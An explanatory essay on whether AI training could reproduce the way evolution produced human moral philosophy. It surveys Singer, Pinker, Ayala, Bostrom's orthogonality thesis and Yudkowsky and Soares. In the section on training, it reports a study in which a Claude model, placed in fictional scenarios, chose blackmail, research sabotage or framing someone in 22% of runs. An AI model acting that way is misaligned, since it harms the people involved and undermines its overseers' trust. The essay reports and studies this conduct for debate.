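# Moral philosophy as a byproduct of selection for intelligence, and whether AI training could repeat it

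## What is being compared: natural selection, moral reflection and model training

Natural selection shaped the human mind through survival and reproduction. Presumably no human ancestor left more children because they had a sound theory of justice, yet humans have produced theories of justice, including those of Plato and John Rawls. People who have read neither still argue about whether a tax or a war is fair, and sometimes change their minds. Moral reflection means asking whether one's own norms and aims are right, giving reasons, and revising the norms when the reasons go against them. Moral philosophy is its systematic, written form.

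The puzzle interests people who think about artificial intelligence because AI training seems to parallel natural selection. Developers train AI systems largely by rewarding success at tasks such as solving equations or fixing software, and these rewards have nothing to do with moral insight. If selection for getting by in the world produced moral philosophers anyway, then training for success at tasks might produce a system that can reflect on right and wrong and acts on its conclusions. Some optimists about AI expect something like this. How good the parallel is depends on exactly what evolution produced and what developers do when they train a model.

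### Adaptations and byproducts

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of those differences lead to more surviving offspring than others. Over many generations, the helpful variants become common. The process has no foresight or goal, so when biologists write that selection "favours" or "rewards" a trait, they mean that individuals with the trait leave more descendants.

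An adaptation is a trait that spread because of its own effect on survival and reproduction, such as haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. A byproduct spreads because it comes along with another trait that selection favours. BBVA OpenMind's *Evolution's Useless Traits* gives the example of blood's red colour, which brings the animal no advantage and follows from the structure of haemoglobin. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin called such traits spandrels, after the curved triangles of wall that a builder inevitably creates by setting a dome on arches. At St Mark's in Venice, those triangles carry mosaics so fine that a visitor might think the architect made the space for them. A byproduct can similarly pick up a use later, which makes it easy to mistake for an adaptation.

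Antarctic icefish are the only vertebrates with neither red blood cells nor haemoglobin, according to Quanta Magazine's *Icefish Study Adds Another Color to the Story of Blood* (2019). Their white blood takes up oxygen that diffuses from the freezing seawater through their large gills and smooth skin. Herring and icefish both get oxygen to their tissues, but only the herring has red blood, because the colour comes from haemoglobin rather than from the need to deliver oxygen.

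Much of the argument about AI is over how moral reflection is related to intelligence. If reflection comes with intelligence itself, any sufficiently intelligent system will have it. If it comes only with the way humans became intelligent, a system that reaches the same abilities by another route may lack it.

The most common view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, is that the general human capacity for moral judgment is an adaptation rather than a byproduct, perhaps because it held groups together and helped them cooperate. In *The Difference of Being Human* (2010), the biologist Francisco Ayala argues that the capacity is a consequence of intellectual powers that selection favoured for other reasons. Neither view settles where particular moral judgments come from. Even if the capacity is an adaptation, some moral conclusions could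 owe as little to evolution as conclusions in physics do. Ancient emotions could also steer nearly everything people do with the capacity, even if it is a byproduct.

### Feeling, reasoning and being moved

Discussions of "the evolution of morality" often don't specify what evolved. The overview in PhilPapers' *Evolution of Morality* lists this vagueness among the field's main difficulties, because altruism, cooperation, kindly emotions and the ability to follow norms are easy to confuse with morality and with one another. The comparison with AI is clearer if it separates moral feelings and norms from reasoning about norms, and both from being motivated by the conclusions.

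Feelings and norms include sympathy, guilt, resentment of cheats, and the rules that a group enforces on its members. Some of these seem older than humanity. In a well-known experiment, capuchin monkeys protested when they saw a companion get a better reward for the same task. Chimpanzees sometimes react badly to unequal rewards even when they get the larger one. Some researchers dispute what these reactions mean.

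Reasoning about norms starts when somebody examines a norm or a feeling. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person learns that evolution has disposed people to favour their own group, decides in light of this that the favouring is unwarranted, and adopts a more egalitarian view. Moral philosophy here means this kind of reasoning. It is the puzzling part, because a treatise on impartiality is harder to connect with reproductive success than a monkey's indignation is.

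Moral concern is being moved to act by the interests of others, or by what one judges right. People can reason about morality without it. Someone may find no fault in an argument that she ought to give half her income to distant strangers, and still keep the money. Concern can also occur without much reasoning, as when a person jumps into a river after a stranger's child and has no theory of why. Because the two so often occur together in humans, philosophers have a single term, "normative guidance", for the ability to be motivated by norms through judgments about how people ought to act. Combining them is convenient when discussing human evolution, but for AI it obscures the main worry, which is that a system might write an excellent treatise on duty that had no effect on its conduct. The optimistic conclusion requires both reasoning and concern, and evidence for one is not automatically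 evidence for the other.

In each case, what a system can do (its capabilities) may differ from what it tends to do without being asked (its dispositions). The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, for example, accepts that people can reason their way to a moral judgment but thinks they rarely do. He argues that they mostly invent reasons for verdicts their emotions have already reached.

Language models show a gap too. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) placed nine leading models in three simulated jobs, each with a dilemma. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and finds a developing chemical leak, but has instructions to wait for legal review before it intervenes. The study presented each dilemma in five wordings, keeping every morally relevant fact and every number the same, and ran each version a hundred times. Wording alone changed the share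 of runs in which a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. The dilemmas were designed to be hard, with two defensible options each, so the figure measures inconsistency rather than a tendency to do wrong. A model whose choice changes with the wording has no settled disposition on the matter, however well it might discuss the same dilemma in an essay.

### How developers make a language model

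A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of numerical weights that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers set the weights by gradient-based training. They score the network's output, calculate which small change to each weight would improve the score, make all the changes at once, and repeat the process an enormous number of times. Today's models go through roughly three stages of training, which differ in what the score measures.

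In pretraining, the score measures how well the network predicts text. The text is mostly human writing, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts its scale at trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books, academic papers and open-source code. Predicting it well takes knowledge of whatever the text is about. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a network can continue correctly only if it has learned something equivalent to long multiplication. Likewise, to continue a story about a man whose friend asks him for a reference for a job they both want, the network has to model what each of them wants and believes. Learning to do this lets it simulate personas, characters with their own traits and values.

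The next stage trains the network towards one described character, the assistant that users will talk to. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the values it intends Claude to have in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). These include moral concern as well as good reasoning: "genuine care and ethical motivation", together with the practical wisdom to apply it. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude models use the document to write practice material, including conversations, responses that fit the described values, and rankings of possible responses, and that the company trains later models on the results. The trained model may still not match the description. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on these methods, calls such a constitution a training input and not a statement of how the model finally behaves.

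In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested a Claude model in fictional scenarios where it could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training it on about ten thousand examples of an assistant declining very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

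The last stage is reinforcement learning on task outcomes. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each one, for example by comparing the answer with a known one or running the code's tests, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. "Narrow reward" refers to the training signal at this stage, which scores only success at a specific kind of task. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and web search, describes first using worked examples to teach the model how to respond, then using reinforcement learning to improve it on single-domain tasks such as mathematics and code. In practice the stages are less distinct. Anthropic, for example, also uses reinforcement learning to train Claude's character, and the reward there is not narrow in this sense.

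Rewarding a model for a narrow skill can also change abilities the reward doesn't measure, an effect called spillover. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on mathematics problems with checkable answers, with almost no programming among them, raised a model's score on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, by 24.4 points from 58.5. Training on chat prompts raised it by about as much. Skill at checkable problems evidently transfers quite easily between domains, but the quality of open-ended answers did not follow in the same way. Training runs that ended with nearly identical accuracy on checkable tasks scored anywhere from 29.9 to 61.2 on one benchmark of open-ended writing. Moral reflection is also less similar to mathematics than programming is.

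By the time a network is trained on narrow reward, it has already learned from an enormous amount of moral argument, and its developers may have deliberately trained it on moral reasoning. If a commercial model reasons well about ethics, that is therefore weak evidence that success at tasks leads to moral reasoning, because the ability could have come from either of those earlier sources.

### The orthogonality thesis

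The orthogonality thesis, a well-known claim in the theory of AI risk, challenges the optimistic expectation. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues roughly that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it might ultimately want. For example, a superb planner might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular beach.

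Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Because of this definition, he argues, the thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully understood them would be moved to act on them. A system might be brilliant at finding means to ends and lack whatever further faculty it takes to understand moral facts. The thesis is also a claim about what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a powerful system any goal one likes would be easy in practice.

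The possibility of a brilliant and amoral mind doesn't establish how often a real process of selection or training would produce one. Human evolution is the only process known to have led to general intelligence, and moral reflection appeared along with it. If that was no coincidence, amoral superintelligence might be possible but hard to reach by any route that developers actually take. The orthogonality thesis would still be true but would lose much of its practical importance. Bostrom expected the opposite. He thought that evolved social creatures might well share something like human loyalties and resentments but an artificial mind need not, and that it would be easier to build one with a simple goal than one with human-like values. He was writing in 2012, before developers' usual first step was to train their systems to predict what humans write.

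There are three positions on whether AI training could produce moral philosophy as human evolution did. The optimistic position is that general reasoning ability brings moral philosophy with it, in machines as in people. The pessimistic position is that the human outcome was a historical accident that AI training will not repeat. The sceptical position is that evolution is the wrong comparison for model training. The disagreement is over five questions: whether moral reflection went unrewarded in human history; whether intelligence brings moral concern or only skill at moral reasoning; whether reflection finds moral truth or extends the values a mind starts with; whether training allows models to develop abilities it does not reward; and what language models inherit from human writing, and how narrow reward changes that inheritance.

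## The optimistic case: general reason brings moral philosophy with it

Optimists think that moral philosophy came to humans as an extra, along with a general ability to reason, and that AI systems may acquire it in the same way. In its strongest form the argument goes like this:

1. Natural selection favoured general reasoning in humans, because it helped them find food, avoid danger and deal with one another.
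2. People who can reason generally cannot confine the ability to the subjects that made it useful.
3. When they apply it to their own norms, they end up doing moral philosophy.
4. AI training also favours general reasoning.
5. So AI training will probably produce systems that are competent at moral philosophy too.

Premises 1 and 4 are empirical. Biologists and psychologists can investigate what selection favoured, and anyone who tests models can investigate what training favours. Premise 2 is partly empirical and partly philosophical. Whether human reasoning spread to useless subjects is a factual question, but whether it had to depends partly on what reasoning is. Premise 3 is mostly philosophical. Historians can find out when people began to question their norms, but history alone cannot settle whether any good reasoner would have asked the same questions. The conclusion needs the word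 "probably" because it is an induction from a single species.

The conclusion is only about competence. An optimist who also expects AI systems to care about what is right needs a further premise.

### Wallace's puzzle about the forager's brain

The first two premises go back to an old problem in evolutionary theory. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection alongside Charles Darwin, argued in 1870 that it could not explain the human mind. Law, government, science and even chess require long chains of abstract reasoning, and people who lived by hunting and gathering did none of these things. Wallace held that selection gives a species only what it needs, and that a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for a forager. Yet foragers, he wrote, had brains "very little inferior to that of a philosopher". He concluded that a superior intelligence had guided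 human evolution.

Few scientists accept that conclusion, but the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) takes the puzzle seriously in *The Cognitive Niche*. Foragers had no opportunity to do mathematics or philosophy, and doing so would not have helped them leave more children. He argues that selection favoured practical reasoning, and that people can apply the same mental abilities to abstract subjects.

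Most food is part of some other organism's body, and that organism has usually evolved a defence, such as speed, armour or poison. Other predators evolve countermeasures over many generations, but humans work theirs out within a lifetime by thinking about causes and cooperating. The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore named this way of living the cognitive niche. Pinker takes an example from Napoleon Chagnon, who described how Yanomamö men hunt armadillos. The men recognise an occupied burrow by the cloud of insects at its entrance. They smoke the burrow with slow-burning material from old termite nests and find the other exits by looking for the smoke. On one hunt they dug several holes without success, so one man knotted the end of a vine, fed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others put their ears to the ground. They dug where they heard the knot and found the armadillo.

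To find armadillos with vines, the men had to combine what they knew about insects, smoke, sound and distance, and they did some of this on the spot. It is hard to believe that selection favoured a specific instinct for the task, so this is good evidence that general reasoning was useful to foragers, which supports premise 1.

Language made this kind of reasoning more useful. Someone who gives away a fish no longer has it, but someone who teaches another person to fish still knows how. People who could talk could therefore share valuable know-how with little loss to themselves, so they had more to gain from cooperating. Pinker thinks that reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together because each made the others more useful.

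Pinker uses ordinary speech to explain how people got from armadillos to philosophy. English speakers say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, but also that an inheritance went to Fred and that a meeting went from three to four. They talk about forcing a door and forcing a person. Pinker takes this as a sign that people think about ownership, time and influence partly with abilities that evolved for dealing with places and pushes. Children extend the pattern by themselves. One asked, "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", a phrase children don't pick up from adults. In experiments, simple spatial reasoning also interferes with people's thoughts about time and possession. Using spatial abilities this way is useful because the same logic applies. If a ball rolls from the table to the floor, it is now on the floor and was not there before. Likewise, if Michael gives Lisa the ball,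 she owns it now and did not own it before.

This makes premise 2 plausible, at least for humans, since a mind that can reapply its practical abilities in this way is not obviously limited to useful subjects. But Pinker adds that people do not do this readily. In most times and places, he writes, human morality has been a mixture of intuitions about purity, authority, loyalty, conformity and reciprocity, rather than general ideas of fairness and justice. Some people invented the general ideas, and everyone else can learn them. So general reasoning makes moral philosophy possible, but reaching it may take a long time, a good education or an unusual person. Pinker also counts sympathy, gratitude and guilt, the feelings that human moral philosophers started from, among the adaptations for cooperation, so in his account only the abstract uses of the mind are byproducts.

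The philosopher Andrew Brigham (2019) gives a related answer in *Neural Reuse and the Evolution of Higher Cognition*. He argues that logic and mathematics use brain regions that evolved for perception and movement, so selection did not have to build special regions for them. He is arguing against Wallace and the contemporary philosopher Thomas Nagel, who also doubts that natural selection can explain such abilities.

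If selection mostly favoured learning from other people, premise 1 gives too much credit to reasoning. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, fairly weak individual intelligence can produce techniques that no single genius could invent, if a whole population keeps inventing and selecting practices for generations. Bitter manioc, for example, contains cyanide, and people make it edible by leaching and toasting it at length. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over the years, so a cook who trusted her own judgment would stop too early, and she does better to copy everyone else. The optimistic argument might still hold, because a language model also starts by learning from an enormous number of other people.

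### Ayala's three abilities

The biologist Ayala has argued since 1987 that intelligence like ours necessarily brings a capacity for moral judgment, a stronger claim than Pinker's. In his view, that capacity requires only the abilities to foresee the consequences of an action, judge some outcomes to be better than others, and choose between courses of action. Pulling a trigger, for example, becomes a moral act when the person can foresee that the bullet will kill someone, can judge that death to be better or worse than the victim's survival, and could have chosen not to shoot.

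Ayala thinks the abilities to foresee the results of one's actions, judge their value and choose between alternatives all came with the intelligence that selection favoured for making tools. To make a knife, a person has to picture cutting something that is not there yet, and somebody who can do this can also picture other results of her actions. Judging value takes abstraction, because she has to group things into general classes before she can compare them. Choosing takes the ability to imagine the alternatives. Ayala doubts that selection favoured moral judgment directly, because how people act can affect how many children they leave, but merely judging an act to be wrong is unlikely to. He allows that moral judgment could have become an adaptation later, by making groups more cooperative, and other researchers think that selection favoured it from early on.

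Ayala finds the idea in Darwin, who wrote in 1871 that "any animal whatever, endowed with well-marked social instincts" would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect approached the human level. Ayala takes this to mean that conscience is a necessary consequence of high intelligence. But Darwin was describing social animals, and an AI system might have the intellect without the social instincts. Darwin added that another social species might have a sense of right and wrong that led it to behave very differently from humans. Ayala similarly attributes the content of moral codes to culture. So even if his argument applies to AI, it implies only that an intelligent system will make moral judgments, not which ones it will make.

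The three abilities also seem too easy to have. A program that plans delivery routes predicts the cost of each route, ranks the routes and picks one, and nobody thinks it has a conscience. Ayala could reply that the program lacks abstract concepts and free choice. It also lacks any regard for how its choices affect people, a requirement that comes from his definition of moral behaviour as acting with sympathetic attention to one's effect on others. He thinks empathy, too, is surely associated with advanced intelligence, because intelligence lets people understand what harms or benefits others. An intelligent system will plausibly be able to tell when somebody will be hurt, but it is much less clear that it will care.

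### Singer's escalator of reason

The most detailed account of how reasoning turns into moral philosophy comes from Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He compares reasoning to an escalator that goes up out of sight, so someone who steps on cannot know where she will get off. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, for example, is supposed to have opened Euclid's geometry at a theorem he thought was impossible, then followed the proof back through earlier theorems until he had to accept it. Counting presumably helped early humans survive, but people who count and share out nuts will sooner or later discover fractions and, much later, irrational numbers, which had nothing to do with survival. On this view, selection explains why people can count, but most of what they went on to discover follows from the logic of numbers.

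Singer suggests that ethics developed in a similar way. He begins with a group of early humans who help their relatives, return favours and resent cheats, as some other social animals do. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag her tail at another without justifying the difference. Once people have language, they can ask each other, "Why did you do that?" They can also talk about past and future events, and so compare what a man did today with what he said last month. A judgment, unlike a growl, appeals to a standard that people can apply to other cases.

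Next, the group limits what counts as an answer. Suppose a woman takes nuts that others have gathered but lets nobody take hers. She cannot defend this by saying that it benefits her, because everyone else could say the same. She needs a reason the others could accept, for instance that great warriors deserve a larger share. She may offer this reason because she is a great warrior herself, but it commits her to giving any equally good warrior just as many nuts, and to taking fewer when she gets old. Her claim also extends to other people because "warrior" is a general word.

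Singer thinks that for a long time most reasons of this kind appealed to custom. Applying a custom takes some reasoning, since people have to decide which past cases resemble the present one, but they don't have to ask whether the custom is good. Meeting people with other customs can lead them to ask. The Greek historian Herodotus tells how Darius, the king of Persia, asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers. They refused at any price. He then asked some Indians, who by custom ate their dead parents, what it would take to make them burn the bodies, and they begged him not to mention such a horror. Socrates went further and questioned the definitions his fellow Athenians relied on. He asked, for example, whether justice can mean giving back what one owes if that would require returning a borrowed weapon to a friend who has since gone mad.

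Singer's examples depend on writing, though he does not treat it as a separate step. Herodotus's readers could compare the customs of peoples they would never meet. Athens executed Socrates, but his questions survived because Plato and others wrote down versions of them. English judges could reason carefully from precedent because they had records of earlier decisions. People can forget or deny what they said in conversation, but a written principle keeps its wording, so a stranger can later point out a case it covers that its author did not have in mind.

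The last step extends the reasoning beyond the group. If I accept that "it benefits me" does not justify what I do to my neighbour, then "it benefits my society" seems an equally poor justification for what my society does to another, because every society could say the same. Singer concludes that people who reason consistently will be drawn towards giving equal weight to the similar interests of everyone, and eventually of every animal that can feel pleasure or pain.

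His examples include the law of inheritance. In many parts of Europe foreigners could not inherit property, and if a German who owned property in France died, the French state took it. The leaders of the French Revolution had made brotherhood one of their ideals, and nothing in the idea of human brotherhood excludes a German. In 1790 the National Assembly abolished the rule on the ground that it violated this principle. A few years later Napoleon's legal code reversed part of the reform, giving the right only to foreigners whose own countries gave the same right in return. France dropped that condition in 1819. England did not give foreigners the same inheritance rights as British subjects until 1870.

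French law's detour through reciprocity is interesting because evolution easily explains returning favours, yet the law later moved beyond it. But this is one case, chosen to illustrate a theory, and growing trade between countries might have produced the same laws without much help from philosophy. Edward Westermarck, writing earlier in the twentieth century, thought that people's sympathies widened as their communities grew from villages into nations. Singer accepts that this happened, but thinks that reasoning contributed as well. He points out that Confucius, Rabbi Hillel and the Indian epic the Mahabharata all advise people not to do to others what they would hate to suffer themselves. The agreement is impressive, but these teachings all came from humans with similar emotions and social lives, so it cannot show what a reasoner without those emotions would conclude.

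Singer also answers the objection that selection should have eliminated helping strangers who cannot return the favour, because it puts the helper at a disadvantage. He agrees that selection probably would have done so if people helped strangers only out of a warm feeling for everybody. But if the helping comes from reasoning, selection could remove it only by removing the ability to reason, which is far too useful to lose. This reply works only if the ability to reason well and the ability to see the case for wider concern are the same ability. Singer thinks they are, and that anyone who can follow Euclid can also grasp that, from an objective point of view, her own interests matter no more than anyone else's. He concedes that if the link were easy to break, selection would have broken it. Premise 2 depends on this link more than on anything else.

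Singer acknowledges that seeing the case for wider concern does not make people act on it. When he was writing, 94 per cent of people in Britain did not give blood, and some of them surely reasoned as well as the donors did. He thinks the discomfort of inconsistency gives people some motive to live by the principles they defend in public. But a thorough hypocrite can avoid inconsistency by making self-interest her only real principle and using moral argument to impress others. Singer thinks most people have too much natural sympathy and too many emotional ties to their community to live like this. It is an open question whether similar reasons would hold for an AI system.

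### Wei Dai's question

The optimistic argument from the human case assumes that humans are fairly good at philosophy. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI, thought this needed explaining. In the 2010 blog post *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai pointed out that evolution is short-sighted and could not have prepared people for philosophical problems their ancestors never met, so one might have expected almost no progress. Yet people went from having no concept of probability to a theory of gambles, then to a theory of how to revise beliefs in light of evidence, and recently found what look like faults in that theory.

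The post compares humans with an imaginary expected utility maximiser. For each possible action, this system multiplies the value of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. It gets its probabilities from a starting rule, which it updates as evidence comes in. Dai argues that such a system could be highly intelligent and still never realise that its starting rule was wrong. Humans who study the same rule can apparently see what is wrong with it. So in at least one imaginable design, great skill at choosing means to an end comes without the ability to do philosophy.

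*Metaphilosophical Mysteries* lists three possible explanations for human philosophical ability, and Dai did not know how to tell which was right. The ability might be almost universal among possible minds, with the utility maximiser as a rare exception, in which case AI systems will very likely have it. Evolution might have produced it as a side effect of selecting for something else. Whether AI systems develop it would then depend on whether training favours the same thing. Or the ability might be rare and humans might just have been lucky, in which case nobody should count on AI training repeating that luck. The optimistic argument depends on one of the first two explanations being right.

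Dai was more hopeful about decision theory than about ethics, where objective truth either does not exist or is much harder to find. In his preface, Singer admits that two and a half thousand years of moral philosophy have not produced generally accepted results about the fundamental nature of ethics. An optimist who argues from the successes of human philosophy therefore has less evidence in ethics than in probability theory. In a later post, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai warned that a powerful AI guided by mistaken philosophical ideas would probably cause waste on an astronomical scale.

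### The argument applied to AI

*Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest essay for the research organisation Forethought by the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog, applies the comparison with evolution directly to AI. It starts from the fact that people know many things they cannot check, such as that stars go on existing after they recede beyond the visible universe, or that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago with every sign of age. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that people also know the answers to some hard philosophical questions. Evolution made people clever and gave them intuitions because these helped them to reproduce, and this eventually led to philosophical ability.

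Bentham's Bulldog adds that AI developers will probably train for something closer to philosophical competence than evolution selected for, since they want systems that think clearly about important subjects. If humans became reasonably good at philosophy without anyone aiming for it, AI systems should become better. This strengthens the case for capable AI philosophers, but it differs from the byproduct argument because it relies on what developers choose to train for.

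The byproduct argument depends on premise 4, which has some experimental support. In *Where and What to Reward?*, training on mathematics problems made a model much better at programming. Its open-ended writing improved less reliably, and a philosophy essay is surely closer to open-ended writing than to code.

One worry in the essay is that machines may lack some of the ways humans gain moral knowledge. A system that has never felt pain, for example, might be unable to see what is bad about it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AI systems learn from human data and will pick up human intuitions, and that current models already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. A second reply is that if consciousness turns out to be necessary, people could build conscious systems to do the moral thinking. The agreement of current models is weak evidence, because a model that has learned to predict human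 text will produce the sentence "pointless pain is bad" whether or not it has grasped anything about pain. And if its moral intuitions come from human writing, they are not a product of general reasoning, so they cannot support the argument from premises 1 to 4.

In the essay, Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at "maybe 60%" that it is possible in principle to build AI systems that get the important moral questions right. The estimate does not cover when this would happen, whether anyone would do it, or whether such systems would act on what they discovered. It includes the possibility that people succeed only through deliberate effort, so it is not the probability that moral competence arises as a side effect of ordinary training.

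The essay describes two such efforts. In one, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning. Developers use the grades to produce better systems, which then grade the next generation, and so on. This assumes that good philosophy is easier to recognise than to write. Carl Shulman proposes the other, which is to build several superintelligent systems that form beliefs in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition. People would see which system did best on questions they could check, then ask it the questions they couldn't check.

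Competence can arrive by default only if building a competent system is possible in principle, so on the essay's figures the default route is at most about 60 per cent likely. Bentham's Bulldog gives no estimate for the default route itself. Superintelligence might require a general intelligence that also gets philosophy right, but the essay says only that this "could" go either way. It claims more confidently that even if AI systems do not find the right answers, they will probably get closer to them than humans do.

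Forethought is funding an *AI philosophy competition* that stopped taking entries on 31 October 2026, with results due at the end of January. The judges are philosophers, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and entrants have to explain how they produced each essay. A strong winner would show what people can get out of current systems when they try hard, but it would be much weaker evidence of what these systems do by default.

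The essay's most serious doubt about the default route is that reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more coherent. A thinker who reasons impeccably from false moral assumptions may end up with consistent but false beliefs. This could happen on Singer's escalator, at the step from one's own society to all others. A nationalist can agree that "it benefits me" justifies nothing and still hold that everyone ought to put their own country first, because sharing a country creates obligations. He allows foreigners to favour their own countries too, so he is not making an exception for himself. He may be wrong, but it is hard to show that he is inconsistent, and a system that only removed inconsistencies would leave his view unchanged.

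Bentham's Bulldog argues against the idea that good philosophy is only a matter of form. The hypothesis that the universe appeared five minutes ago is consistent, yet people know it is false, so human knowledge must rest on more than consistency. Whatever gives people that knowledge might work for AI systems too. The argument is fair for the age of the universe, but applying it to ethics requires that people already have moral knowledge of the same sort, and many philosophers deny that reflection tracks moral truth at all.

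## The pessimistic case: the human outcome was an accident that AI training will not repeat

Pessimists can accept Singer's story about how reasoning widened human concern and still doubt that it would do the same in a machine. The early humans in that story helped their relatives and resented cheats before anyone asked them for reasons. Pessimists think these tendencies, and much of what later widened them, depended on details of our species' history. An AI system without that history might follow every step of Singer's argument and not care about the conclusion.

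Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have developed this view in some detail. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would very probably kill everyone. *Human Values Are Contingent* (2025), part of the book's online supplement, suggests how humans became kind. "Contingent" means that this outcome depended on particular circumstances and could have been different.

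### From predicting people to caring about them

People often wince when they see a rock fall on someone else's toe. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that this comes from the way early humans predicted one another. In tribal politics it helped to know who was a friend and who was about to turn traitor, but brains are complicated and hard to predict. Because an early human's own brain worked much like everyone else's, she could pretend to want what another person wanted and to know what he knew, and then see what she would think. This pretending was not completely separate from her own feelings, so imagining his pain hurt her a little. Natural selection may later have reused the same machinery to let people form a picture of themselves.

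Yudkowsky and Soares say that the real story is probably more complicated and may begin long before primates. In an earlier essay, *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares used the idea as one example of how a detail of a mind's design could determine whether it becomes kind, but he denied that the idea proves AI systems will lack empathy.

Imagining a feeling may not lead to caring about it. Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that it naturally does in brains like ours. Nobody can try out every situation, so the brain learns to guess how good or bad a new one will be from its resemblance to familiar ones. Another person's pain resembles our own, so the brain treats it as somewhat bad too. Millidge thinks that evolution has often had to reduce this empathy, for example towards rivals and outsiders.

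Steven Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, replies with a comparison between tofu and feta. They look alike, but an adult who has tasted both can dislike tofu without disliking feta. Likewise, a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing two other people hug, but the pleasure would fade as she learned that other people's hugs don't feel like anything to her. Byrnes agrees that people simulate one another by default, but a torturer can do that too. One reader of the post described picturing an opponent's dismay during a late comeback in a strategy game and chuckling at it.

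Byrnes concludes that lasting empathy needs one or more specific evolved mechanisms, which he leaves for later work. He thinks the overlap between thinking about oneself and thinking about others is plausibly part of them. If he is right, the account in *Human Values Are Contingent* is incomplete, because shared machinery alone would not have been enough. This doesn't help the optimists, since it adds another condition for the human outcome. Millidge's view is more hopeful for AI. If he is right, a system that represents its own situation and other people's in similar terms, and learns to predict reward from those representations, would start with some empathy that nobody had designed.

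Goodwill towards people in general takes more than wincing at a neighbour's injury. Humans needed allies as well as relatives, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that evolution gave them rough feelings towards both, because our ancestors were not yet clever enough to work out explicitly whom it was useful to help. Friendship, romantic love and family love then blurred into a general kindness that could attach to anyone. They imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. The aliens might sense that one individual shares 50 per cent of their descent and another only 12.5 per cent, help each accordingly, and cooperate with everyone else only by explicit agreement. They would be good allies, but they would feel no sympathy for strangers.

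*Niceness is unnatural* makes a similar point about trust. Kindness presumably helped our ancestors have more children by winning them allies, but a reputation for honesty or a mind that others can easily read can also win allies. Even minds that earn trust by taking on some of each other's aims could differ in how many they take on, how long their patience lasts and what they count as cheating. Soares also gives the case against his view, which is that perhaps any young mind that grows up among others who reward cooperation will learn to care about them. People without a conscience have not taken over the human population, probably because others can often tell and avoid dealing with them. This is decent evidence that real caring works well among humans, but weaker evidence about a mind that could earn trust in some other way or no longer needed it.

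### Christianity and slavery

The belief that everyone counts equally goes further than goodwill that can extend to anyone. Singer attributes this belief mainly to reasoning, but Yudkowsky and Soares attribute much of it to religion. They think it would be ahistorical to deny that Christianity helped end most slavery through its belief that God made all human beings and that all have equal status in his eyes. The same belief may have helped Christianity to spread, because Christians who cared about the souls of distant peoples sent missionaries to convert them, by persuasion or by force. If so, the idea of human equality spread with a religion that was good at winning converts, much as a byproduct spreads with the trait that selection favours.

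Yudkowsky and Soares would like to believe that people would have reached universalism some other way, but they doubt that history supports this. They add that nobody knows whether a society can stay universalist for more than a century or two without deep belief in a universalist religion.

This treats a large historical question very briefly. Christian societies kept slaves for many centuries, so the belief cannot have been enough, and people may have needed something like Singer's reasoning to see what it implied. Confucius, Hillel and the Mahabharata also show that people came to similar moral rules without Christianity. But a person can sincerely follow the rule of not doing to others what she would hate to suffer, and never count slaves or foreigners among the "others". Yudkowsky and Soares agree that there is surely more than one road to universal kindness, but they doubt that most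 roads lead there.

### Why they expect AI training to miss the first step

The account begins with a creature whose brain resembles the brains it has to predict. A neural network at the start of gradient-based training has no such resemblance to humans. It has no toes or pain signals, so it cannot work out that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. It has to learn about humans as something unlike itself, so the shortcut that may have given humans empathy is not available to it in the same way.

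A later part of the supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), considers the objection that language models learn to predict human conversation, including what people say about betraying a friend. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the model to someone shut in a box with trillions of examples of conversation between two very alien creatures and a vast amount of time to learn to predict them. That person would need some form of intelligence but would not have to become like the creatures, just as someone can learn to predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

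They also use the example of a robot arm. Someone who had seen only biological arms might expect every arm to need soft skin and a supply of blood. A metal arm works well without either, because it can be powered by electricity instead of blood. In their view, kindness might similarly be evolution's way of solving problems that an AI system can solve without it.

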